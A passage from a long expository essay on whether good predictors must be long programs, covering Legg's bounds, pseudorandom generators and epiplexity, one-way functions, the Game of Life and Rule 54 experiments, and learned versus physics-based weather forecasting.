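The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose a long predictor. Most million-bit programs predict nothing useful, and every one that works as a predictor has its own contradicting sequence. The theorem's extra bits also serve a different purpose from those in the table of shortcuts, which is a million bits long because it has to be fast. With unlimited time, a predictor of about 1,021 bits plus a constant would learn the trillion-step rule and every other rule of up to 1,000 bits. Legg's bounds don't show how much length a predictor needs to save a given amount of time.

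Some short predictors learn very complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, a program that always predicts 0 will make about 500,000 mistakes and then no more. A more useful program looks for a repeating block and copies it. It learns the endless repetition of any block, even one of a million random bits, although no program much shorter than a million bits generates that sequence. The predictor gets the missing information from the data. After one pass through the block it has all million bits in memory, which is as much detail as the table contains. Legg's theorem only rules out short predictors that learn every sequence up to a high complexity.

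Legg ended by suggesting that a better theory might have to limit both the programs that generate sequences and the programs that predict them, as a theory in cryptography already did.

### Sequences that look random to every affordable predictor

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips by more than a negligible margin. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that this is equivalent to no polynomial-time predictor being able to guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the programming library JAX, which makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

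Suppose a 10,000-bit program with a 256-bit seed prints a million bits, taking a thousand steps for each. By the definition used so far, this world is not richer than a predictor limited to a million steps, which could easily run the program if it knew the seed. A predictor using the universal prior would lose at most about 10,256 bits in total, the length of the program with the seed written in. But a predictor with limited computing power has to find the seed among 2^256 possibilities. Making the predictor longer hardly helps, because even a million bits can store only 3,906 seeds.

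Finzi and colleagues prove how little an affordable predictor can gain. Among all polynomial-time programs, they consider the one with the smallest sum of its own length and its expected log loss on the whole string. Let *H* be its expected loss and *S* its length, which they call the epiplexity of the data. If the generator stretches *k* random bits to *n*, and no polynomial-time test has an advantage of more than ε(*k*) in telling its output from coin flips, then for some constant *c*

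$$n-2-n\,\varepsilon(k)\;<\;H\;\le\;n+c,\qquad\qquad S\;\le\;c+n\,\varepsilon(k)$$

Predicting fifty-fifty every time loses exactly *n* bits on an output of *n* bits. With a million bits of output and an advantage of one in a trillion, the best program within the computing budget still loses more than 999,997 bits, while someone who knows the seed loses none.

The proof turns any successful predictor into a test. For each *t*, the test checks whether a program gives a string at least 2^*t* times the probability it would have under coin flips. The program's probabilities add up to 1, so coin flips produce such a string with a chance of at most 2^(−*t*). This check takes only polynomial time, so the generator must produce such a string with a chance of at most 2^(−*t*) + ε. These are the only strings on which the program saves *t* bits or more compared with fifty-fifty predictions. Adding up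 the chances for *t* from 1 to *n* shows that the expected saving is at most 1 + *n*ε bits.

The bound on length follows from the bound on loss. The fifty-fifty program's length and loss total about *n* bits, nearly all of it loss. A longer program can't make up for its length by predicting better, so the best program is short. The result also covers long programs, because the definition of a secure generator allows tests to store any amount of information that grows polynomially with the seed's length.

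In this world a bias toward short algorithms gives the right answer, because longer ones predict no better. Dai's searcher and Christiano's scientist could look for a better algorithm for as long as their computing power allowed and would find none. If one-way functions exist, then for some short and fast rules, a reasoner with limited computing power and no access to the seed can't find the regularities that Christiano's argument relies on.

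These guarantees are averages over random seeds. For any particular seed, there is a short and fast predictor with that seed written in, though nobody without the seed could identify it. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) gives a version for single infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, some sequences have descriptions that can be decoded quickly and use only a hundredth of a bit per bit of the sequence, yet no polynomial-time betting strategy can bring their unpredictability below half a bit per bit in the long run.

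A world can also be only partly pseudorandom. If a pseudorandom generator determines when the table of shortcuts is wrong, no predictor we have the computing power to run can do noticeably better than the table. Someone who kept looking for "increasingly better algorithms" would then have reached the best one they could run without being able to tell that they had.

### If one-way functions do not exist

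Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested, without proof, that efficient general prediction would be possible if one-way functions don't exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives the modern statement of the result, that "universal extrapolation" is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation means taking the output of any fast program that uses random bits and producing random bits that could have led to it, with roughly the right probabilities. A predictor can then run the program forward from those bits to see what might come next.

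Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied a proof and built a predictor from it. The program they extrapolate is a universal machine that runs on coin flips and stops after *t* steps. Finding coin flips that fit the data amounts to drawing a program from the posterior of a universal prior with a time limit. If the data come from a fast enough source with a *d*-bit program, that program's prior weight of about 2^(−*d*) limits the total error, as in Solomonoff's bound. The predictor comes within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the steps, provided the number of observations is at least a constant times

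$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^{2}\,\delta}$$

For a 1,000-bit source, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is a million observations times the constant. The best general method in a world without one-way functions therefore relies on a length bias.

The method works for typical sources but not all. Its running time grows exponentially with what Hirahara and Nanashima call the computational depth of the hidden information, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe that information if it must be quickly recoverable from the description. Fast processes rarely produce deep information, and the chance that the depth exceeds *k* falls roughly as 2^(−*k*).

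The predictor needs at least as much time as the source, which is a more serious limit for Dai's question. "Efficient" here means that the predictor's running time is at most some fixed power of the source's. For the trillion-step rule, it would need at least a trillion steps, so the theorem doesn't help a predictor limited to a million. Such a predictor might be unable to predict even a world without one-way functions.

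Hirahara and Nanashima also prove that if an efficient method could do even slightly better than guessing, on average, for every kind of fast rule, then one-way functions could not exist, and near-optimal prediction would therefore be possible too.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if it is hard, on average, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. So an efficient way to compute these lengths would also give an efficient way to predict.

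Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) show in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that if an efficient method can estimate these lengths for every string, then an efficient predictor works for every fast source, including the deep ones. They also describe a family of polynomial-time predictors that needs no unproved assumption. If some efficient algorithm can predict a source's next bits to a given accuracy, so can a member of this family.

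This comes close to Dai's idea of an algorithm as good as any other we have the computing power to run, whatever its length, but it draws programs at random, which favours short ones. The predictor cuts the data into short blocks and gives the earlier blocks to random programs as input. It keeps drawing until a program's output begins with the part of the current block already seen, then uses the rest of that output as its forecast. A program of *l* bits turns up about once in 2^*l* draws. Unless a shorter program can work out the table of shortcuts from the earlier data, the predictor would need around 2^1,000,000 draws to make any use of the table. For a fixed table this number is a constant, so it doesn't affect the theorem, but Hirahara and Nanashima concede that a large hidden constant may make their algorithm too slow in practice.

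As of October 2026, researchers did not know which of these worlds is ours. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, compare five general learning goals, from extrapolating any fast source to doing slightly better than chance on average. If one-way functions exist, none of the five is achievable. They add that the success of machine learning is no evidence against the existence of one-way functions. The five goals require guarantees for every rule that a circuit of a given size can compute, and nobody has shown that current methods meet them. Those methods can do well on the data people give them and still fail on the output of a cipher.

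*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Nanashima and Hirahara, April 2026) studies the possibility that one-way functions don't exist but some problems with easily checked solutions are still hard on average. In that case, efficient near-optimal prediction is possible for typical fast sources, but no efficient method can reliably estimate, even roughly, the length of the shortest program that predicts a given source well. A predictor could then do about as well as possible without finding that program or even knowing its length.

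## Simple rules watched by an observer who cannot run them: the Game of Life and Rule 54

A predictor with limited computing power can learn nothing from the output of a pseudorandom generator, but it can learn and use patterns produced by other short rules, even when it can't run those rules. The best-known examples are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together at each step. A cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbours.

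The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on a two-dimensional grid in which every cell is live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A cell has two possible states and between zero and eight live neighbours, which makes 18 cases, so 18 bits are enough to write down the rule, and a program that applies it to a grid needs little more.

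Running the rule takes most of the computation. The state of one cell after *k* generations depends on a square of (2*k* + 1)² starting cells, and working inward from that square takes *k*(4*k*² − 1)/3 updates, or 1.3 billion for 1,000 generations. A predictor limited to a million steps, at one update per step, can predict the cell only 90 generations ahead.

To look further ahead, the predictor has to use the patterns that the rule produces. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four generations, one cell further along a diagonal. A glider that meets nothing therefore moves 250 cells in 1,000 generations, which takes one division to work out. But the predictor must also be able to recognise gliders, and to know about blocks that stay still, patterns that oscillate, and the results of collisions, which vary with angle and timing. Every such fact makes the program longer.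 Life therefore has both the short physics and the long approximation in Christiano's argument.

### The best program within a time limit

The epiplexity that Finzi and colleagues calculated for pseudorandom generators belongs to a general theory, which they published in January 2026 and which covers this situation too. It works for any time limit *T*. The programs it compares must be able to calculate the probability of any string of *n* bits and draw random strings with those probabilities, each within *T*(*n*) steps. The best program is the one with the smallest two-part code, which is its own length plus its expected log loss on the data *X*:

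$$P_T^{*}=\underset{P\ \text{within}\ T}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Its length is the epiplexity, *S*_T, and its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, *H*_T. Epiplexity therefore measures how much structure is worth learning for an observer with time *T*, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

To see how the choice works, suppose the world of the trillion-step rule has produced ten million bits, and each prediction is limited to a million steps.

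| Program | Length in bits | Expected loss | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | no |
| The crude predictor | 1,000 | 1,944,000 | 1,945,000 | yes |
| The table of shortcuts | 1,000,000 | 808,000 | 1,808,000 | yes |
| The program that reasons its way to the table | 11,000 | 922,000 | 933,000 | yes |

Without the reasoning program, the table would give the shortest total description, and the epiplexity would be a million bits. For an observer with time to run the rule, it would be only 1,000 bits. With just a million bits of data, the crude predictor would give a shorter total than the table, because the table could not save enough bits to offset its own length.

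The program that reasons does better than the table because it replaces most of the table's million bits with a trillion steps of computation. (The figures assume this program predicts like the crude predictor for the first million observations, while it is still computing.) Epiplexity thus counts only the structure that a program can't derive in the time allowed.

### A definition of emergence

People often say that gliders "emerge" from the rules of Life, since nothing in the rules mentions them. Finzi and colleagues turn this into a comparison between two predictors, one with a time limit *T*₁ and one with a limit *T*₂ that grows faster with the size of the grid. Both receive the starting state *X*. Let Φ be one step of the automaton and Φᵏ be *k* steps, where *k* may depend on the size *n*. The system is epiplexity-emergent if, as *n* grows,

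$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X)\mid X)-S_{T_2}(\Phi(X)\mid X)=\Theta(1)$$

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X)-S_{T_2}(\Phi^k(X)\mid X)=\omega(1)$$

The first line requires the gap between the two predictors' program lengths to stay within fixed limits when they predict one step. The second requires the gap to grow without limit when they predict many steps. In Life, both predictors could use the rule to predict one step. For many steps, the one with more time could still iterate the rule, but the other would need a catalogue of patterns that grows with the grid.

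Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life satisfies this definition. They expect a proof to be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the emergent behaviour. A proof would also have to show that no short, fast program predicts Life as well as the catalogue does.

Much less has been proved about epiplexity in general. If one-way functions exist, there are data whose epiplexity for polynomial-time programs grows at least in proportion to log *n*. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so this guarantees very little structure. The proof gives no example of such data.

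An anonymous follow-up, *Computational Evidence for Epiplexity-Emergence of Conway's Game of Life*, tested the conjecture on square grids with sides of 8 to 64 cells, for up to 50 generations, with ten random starts. The weak observer simulated only local patches, while the strong one simulated the whole grid. The measured gap stayed about the same for one step and grew for many steps.

This is weak evidence, because four small grid sizes show little about a gap that has to grow forever. The measure also combined each observer's accuracy with how well a file compressor shrinks the changes between two states, and that combination is not a program length. The paper describes gliders and collisions as structure that "only the stronger observer can leverage", but under the definition the weaker observer has to learn more structure, because the stronger one can run the rule.

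### Rule 54: predicting the end or working through the steps

Finzi and colleagues ran their own experiments on simpler automata, in which the cells form a single row and each has two neighbours. Three cells can be in eight combinations of states, so a rule is a list of eight bits, and there are 256 such rules. Each rule's number is its list read as a binary number. Rule 54 is this list:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
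|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first experiment, transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under Rule 15, which is periodic, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under Rule 30, which is chaotic, they made no progress. Under Rule 54, they kept improving with more compute, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are eight bits long, so a rule's length doesn't indicate how much a limited predictor can learn from its output.

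A further experiment tested what happens when a predictor gains enough compute to run the rule. The task was to predict a row 64 steps ahead under Rule 54. One kind of model predicted the final row directly. The other divided the 64 steps into 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages and wrote out the intermediate rows. Finzi and colleagues included these rows when counting the second model's time and bits. They trained networks with widths from 16 to 128 and depths from 1 to 32 layers, and scored them on 100 million cells of final rows.

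At low compute, the direct model had the shorter two-part code. As compute grew, its total code length fell and the learned program became longer. Past a certain amount of compute, the model with 16 stages suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity of the best model dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the 16-stage model had learned the short brute-force solution, while the direct model had been learning ever more kinds of moving patterns and collisions. They measured losses and code lengths, so they are inferring that the direct model represents these patterns.

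Models with 2, 4 or 8 stages had no advantage over direct prediction. Finzi and colleagues suggest that each stage was still too hard for writing out the extra rows to be worthwhile. With eight stages, each stage covers eight steps, so a cell depends on 17 earlier cells, which have 131,072 possible combinations. With 16 stages, a cell depends on nine earlier cells, which have only 512 possible combinations.

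The threshold applies only to transformers. An ordinary program can run Rule 54 for 64 steps on 64 cells with 4,096 updates, or about 6.4 billion for the whole test set. The smallest network in the experiment has roughly 3,000 weights and needs about 600 billion operations just to process the final rows. If the time limit applied to all programs, as in the formal definition, a short simulator would have beaten the networks at every compute level in the experiment. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error, but expect such errors to be small in most cases. They also allow a version of epiplexity that considers only networks a given training method can reach, which better describes what they measured.

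The experiment shows that one kind of limited predictor goes from a long approximation to a short exact method as its compute grows. It doesn't show that any long approximation of Rule 54 is faster than every way of running the rule.

### Reading program length from a training curve

Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate its length as the number of bits somebody would need to repeat the training and get the same network. Counting the bits needed to list the network's weights would greatly overstate how much it has learned, especially if the network is large and there is little training data.

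The simpler of their two methods adds up how much worse the network did on each training example *Z*ᵢ, just before learning from it, than the final network does:

$$|P|\;\approx\;\sum_{i}\Big(\log_2\tfrac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\tfrac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\Big)$$

This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per token to 0.4 over ten million tokens, the area is three million bits. The area is small for a network that learns everything right away, and also for one that never learns anything.

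This method isn't rigorous. Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound on the difference, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit.

The other method, used for the automata, trains a "student" network on examples that a "teacher" network generates. Anyone with a copy of the student can reconstruct each example from a short message, whose length is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. Together, the messages form an actual description of the trained student, and the time needed to decode it is known. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order.

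If the program contained Rule 54, it could generate its own training examples and would not need the messages. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, notes that epiplexity can collapse when the learner receives the simulator's code. The program in the experiment is therefore long only for a predictor that has to learn from examples.

Other papers have adopted epiplexity or pointed out its limits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the two-part code to measure how much structure an agent has learned from its environment. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) says that neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally gives a signal that takes little compute and can train a network directly. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) notes that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle, however learning takes place, and offers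 its own study of the resources learning uses as a complement.

### Rule 30 with some cells hidden

A predictor can also need a longer program than the world does because it sees only part of the world's state. Finzi and colleagues ran Rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid the first *h* cells of the starting row from the network, with *h* from 0 to 5. The program that generates the data only runs the rule and deletes those cells, while the network has to infer what they might have been.

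With *h* hidden cells, there are 2^*h* possible starting rows, so five hidden cells give 32. A predictor can run the rule on all of them and discard those that disagree with each output cell as it appears. The networks' total loss fell to *h* bits, the lowest possible, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with *h*, as it would if they were checking every possible row. The measured epiplexity also rose with *h*.

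The exponential growth need not continue for longer hidden stretches. After four steps, each cell depends on only nine starting cells, so a program could move along the row and track the 256 possible states of the last eight starting cells. The number of states doesn't depend on *h*, although it grows with the number of steps.

A companion experiment used sequences that are easier to work backwards from. A table of random probabilities determined which of eight symbols was likely to follow which, and the networks were given part of this table and a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. They learned to use the probabilities they were given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, whereas the program that generated the data only looked probabilities up. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the networks had all of it or none.

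Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no limit to how many bits longer the best predictor can be than the program that generates the data, even if the predictor has more time. Without time limits, the difference in length would be bounded, because a short program could try every possible input to the generator.

Even a predictor that knows the rule and has time to run it cannot predict some details. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of a chaotic system, magnify small errors by a factor of about 2.7 in every "Lyapunov time", which destroys 1.44 bits of knowledge about the starting state. Ten bits of precision are gone after about seven Lyapunov times. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict 30 Lyapunov times ahead from ten-bit starting values, and it did almost as well without being given those values. But it had learned how often the system visits each region, a butterfly-shaped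 distribution that is hard to see from the equations.

### Older results on length and time

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that restricting a language to programs that are certain to stop can make the shortest program for a function enormously longer. Such languages are called total. Any language becomes total if the machine halts each program at a time limit that grows with the input in some fixed way. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) presents Blum's result as a drawback of total languages. For any chosen blowup, such as 2^(2^*n*), some function's shortest program in the total language is longer than its shortest program in an unrestricted language by at least that much.

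One proof uses the same trick as Putnam's argument. It starts with a list of every program in the total language of up to 2^(2^*m*) bits, where *m* is a large number. It then defines a function that, for input *i*, differs from the output of program *i* on the list, and that is 0 once the list runs out. No program on the list computes this function, so any program for it in the total language must be longer than 2^(2^*m*) bits. Such a program exists, because it can store the function's values for the inputs before the list runs out in a table. An unrestricted program can generate the list and run the programs on it, so it needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number *m*.

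Helm and Young showed a similar result about speed in 1971. For some functions, a program much faster than the one you have must also be much larger, and no computable function limits the increase. But researchers constructed these functions to have this property, and both theorems require exact answers. The theorems make it plausible that a limited predictor of Life needs a long program, but don't prove it.

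Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string in 1988 as the smallest number of steps in which a program can produce it, among programs at most *s* bits longer than the shortest. Ten million bits from the trillion-step world take 10^19 steps with the exact rule. If *s* is about 1.8 million bits, the table and a list of corrections can produce the same string in around 10^10 steps.

*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains the "slow growth law" that depth obeys. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Random starting rows are shallow, so the rows that Rules 30 and 54 produce from them in 64 steps are almost always shallow too. Unlike epiplexity, depth therefore can't distinguish the two rules. Finzi and colleagues similarly complain that the older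 measures in general don't take the observer's computing limits into account.

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young studied how predictors with limited memory handle a sequence that arises where a simple equation is about to become chaotic. It begins 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The *n*th bit is 1 if 2 divides *n* an even number of times (including zero), and 0 otherwise.

A machine with a fixed number of states can't follow this sequence forever, because it can only count so high. If it counts positions in cycles of 1,024, it can predict every bit except one in each cycle. It has to guess that one, and is wrong about once in 3,072 positions. Doubling the number of states halves the error rate, so the best model keeps growing as the predictor gets more memory. A predictor whose memory can grow without limit needs only the short counting rule. Researchers who study automata still use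 Crutchfield and Young's 1989 paper *Inferring Statistical Complexity*, and *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (2026) cites it.

### A length bias that selects long programs

The two-part code's total length is the program's length in bits plus its loss on the data. For a given set of data, minimising this sum is the same as maximising 2^(−|*P*|) times the probability that the program assigns to the data. The selected program is therefore the one with the highest posterior under the universal prior, among programs that run within the time limit. This means that Finzi and colleagues' long programs were selected under a bias towards short ones.

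A bias toward short programs can still select a long one, because the penalty for length applies only once, while a better predictor saves bits on every observation. A scientist who had derived the table of shortcuts could use it from the start, before those savings outweighed the penalty, so the dispute between Cohen and Christiano still matters for predictors with little data.

With enough data, the selected programs can be very long. Finzi and colleagues combine their simpler estimate with published measurements of how language models improve with more data and larger networks. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited compute, their formula gives an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. Ten times as much text would raise it about fivefold. The simpler method tends to overestimate, so the true figures for such networks may be several times smaller.

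A long predictor can also come from a short program that runs for a long time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and the training method is short, but the resulting network has tens of millions of weights. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, does something similar for Life. It stores the future it computes for each block of cells and reuses it whenever the block appears again. The program is short, but its memory can grow very large. It can skip ahead by enormous numbers of generations on regular patterns, but it saves much less computation on disordered grids.

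Silva's search found a 74.5-bit program for the first 500 bits of the centre column of Rule 30, a sequence that looks random. Finzi and colleagues think programs much simpler than today's networks might also model text and images, perhaps by simulating the basic laws of physics. But they think such programs would probably need more computation than any physical observer could ever have.

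## Weather forecasting: a real world richer than the computers that predict it

Weather forecasters predict a system that no computer can simulate exactly. The laws governing the atmosphere fit on a page: Newton's second law applied to a fluid, the conservation of mass, energy and water, and a formula linking the pressure, density and temperature of a gas. But air swirls at every scale, from storms a thousand kilometres wide down to eddies of a few millimetres, and the small swirls affect the large ones. The lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere contain about 5 × 10^27 cubic millimetres of air, far more than any computer could track.

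### A page of laws and a million lines of code

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes. They calculate how the average wind, temperature and humidity in each box change over a few minutes, then repeat the calculation from the new values. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly, has a leading model of this kind. The centre estimates the current weather on a grid of 6,599,680 points (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024), which are about 9 kilometres apart.

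A small cloud may be only a few hundred metres wide, so this 9-kilometre grid misses it. Halving the spacing takes about eight times the computation, because there are four times as many points and the time steps must be half as long. Reducing the spacing to 100 metres would take about 730,000 times as much computation, and the centre's supercomputer already has around a million processor cores.

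Modellers instead write formulas that estimate the effect of whatever the grid misses. One that Hilding Sundqvist and colleagues published in 1989 calculates how much of a box is cloudy from its average relative humidity *H* and a threshold *H*₀:

$$C = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1-H}{1-H_0}}$$

With a threshold of 80 percent, a box at 95 percent humidity is half covered in cloud. This formula was chosen for its plausible shape and does not follow from the laws of motion. Modellers adjust the threshold until the results look right. Other formulas handle rain, turbulence, sunlight and soil. Large weather models have grown to a million lines of code or more, very roughly 300 million bits. So even the conventional model is a long approximation to a short theory, and people wrote it by hand over several decades.

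### Models that learn from past weather

A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the recent state of the atmosphere and outputs the state a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as input and repeats the process. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, beat ECMWF's physics model on most standard measures, but it gave only a single forecast. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters prefer an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Newer networks produce ensembles.

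ECMWF brought its own network, AIFS, into regular service on 25 February 2025. It runs alongside the physics model, and its forecasts come out earlier because it is faster, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). Learned models are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physics models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025).

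*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's cyclone model, which consists of four networks, each with about 180 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model forecasts in six-hour steps, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Each step predicts 84 weather variables at about a million grid points. One chip can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026).

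For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day position forecasts were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, an American physics model for hurricanes with a much finer grid. Physics models had taken about ten years to improve by that much. For weather in general, the network's three-day forecasts were about as good as physics ensemble forecasts that looked 26 hours less far ahead. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced a newer general model in September.

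The cyclone model is a longer program than DeepMind's previous ensemble model, GenCast, but it produces forecasts eight times faster. GenCast has 57 million weights and runs its network 40 times for each step of the forecast. The new model runs its network once per step, so its designers could triple the number of weights and still save time. In their account, the computation required limited the size of the networks, and length itself was not a drawback.

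### What the short theory contributed

A network needs a complete record of past weather to learn from, but observations leave gaps. ECMWF fills them by running its physics model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it towards what stations, balloons and satellites measured. The resulting record, ERA5, describes the whole atmosphere hour by hour. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) explains that AIFS learns first from ERA5 data going back to 1979, and then from recent years in runs of up to three days. In most learned systems, a physics model also helps estimate the starting state for each new forecast.

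The short theory therefore helped people find the long predictor, though not quite as Christiano described. His scientist deduces the approximation from the laws, whereas here a physics model supplied examples and training fitted the network's weights to them. The network can be more accurate than the physics model because ERA5 contains corrections from observations that nobody had when the forecasts were due.

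ERA5 also has some of the physics model's faults. Its grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a cyclone, so its peak winds are too low, and networks trained only on ERA5 tend to repeat the error. Alet and colleagues added an expert-compiled table of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to their training data. The table takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of reconstructed weather, but the network learned from it to predict wind speeds that its own grid can't resolve.

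Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the first models to forecast directly from observations have appeared. Alet and colleagues say that such methods have not yet matched the best operational cyclone forecasts. If these methods did match them, that would show that people can find a good long predictor with much less help from the equations.

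### Why the number of weights overstates the length

At 32 bits per weight, the cyclone model's four networks take about 23 billion bits to write out, about 70 times as many as a million lines of code would. But 23 billion bits is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that makes the same forecasts.

Such a figure can be far too high, even for a tiny network. Suppose a network takes seven bits as input, has two hidden layers of 40 units each, and outputs one bit. It has 2,001 adjustable numbers, which take up about 64,000 bits at 32 bits each. But seven bits have only 128 combinations, so a 128-bit table listing the output for each one can reproduce anything the network does. The 64,000-bit figure is at least 500 times too high because a vast number of different settings give the same outputs.

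Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied networks of exactly this size. They set the weights at random many times and recorded which table each network computed. Some tables came up again and again, although repeats would almost never occur if all 2^128 possible tables were equally likely. The repeated tables were simple, such as ones that are nearly all 0s. The highest probability a table could have fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. Random weights thus behave somewhat like the coin flips in Solomonoff's thought experiment.

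In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this preference by changing how they drew the random weights. They found that the preference almost exactly offsets the much larger number of complex functions, and that networks need it to generalise well from data with a simple pattern. Without it, a network that fits the training data would probably do so with one of the many complex functions.

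The designers of a weather model can therefore choose the most accurate network, whatever its size, and the way networks are built will still favor simple functions. This supports part of Cohen's case. But both studies measured complexity by how well a function's outputs compress, which ignores running time, and they worked mainly with small networks and simple tasks. They don't show how short a program for the cyclone model could be. The two-part code would give a better estimate of that length than the number of weights.

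### Weather beyond the record

Penalizing long algorithms would make little difference for ordinary weather, because the cyclone model's weights, even written out in full, take up only about a seven-thousandth as much space as its training data. A short theory might have an advantage for extreme events, where data are scarce. The equations of motion apply even to a storm stronger than any on record, but a network's training doesn't directly test what it would predict for one.

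Sun and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, an early learned model. They removed the quarter of the training data that contained strong tropical cyclones, roughly those of Category 3 and above, and retrained the network. They then had it forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, whose central pressures all fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The remaining training data included no pressure below 988 in the tropics, and the network's forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

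The network's forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as before, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem. Removing a random quarter of the data while keeping the strong storms did not cause the same problem. The network did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean. It could apply some of what it had learned about strong storms in other oceans, and predicted 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific about as well as a network trained on all the data.

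Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast and other single-forecast networks with ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast on local weather records set in 2020. These included more than 160,000 cases of record heat, counting each grid cell and time separately. The physics model had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

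Part of this result comes from what such networks are trained to predict. A network that minimises squared error should forecast the average of the possible outcomes, so if tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, it should forecast 39. If we check only the days that reached 42, that forecast will always be three degrees too low. A forecaster who always said 42 would look perfect on those days, because this test ignores false alarms.

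*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the earlier study's lead author, compared several ways of scoring the same forecasts. The physics model tended to win when the scoring covered only the extremes that occurred, while the networks generally won when it also accounted for false alarms.

Ensembles avoid the problem because they give a probability for each outcome. Wessel and colleagues tested two of DeepMind's ensemble models on heat in 2022. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For record heat three days ahead, the networks scored 21 and 24 percent better than ECMWF's physics ensemble. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics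 ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the better network. The networks' lead was smaller against measurements from weather stations, where 50 to 52 percent of records were above all their forecasts and 62 to 63 percent were above all the physics ensemble's.

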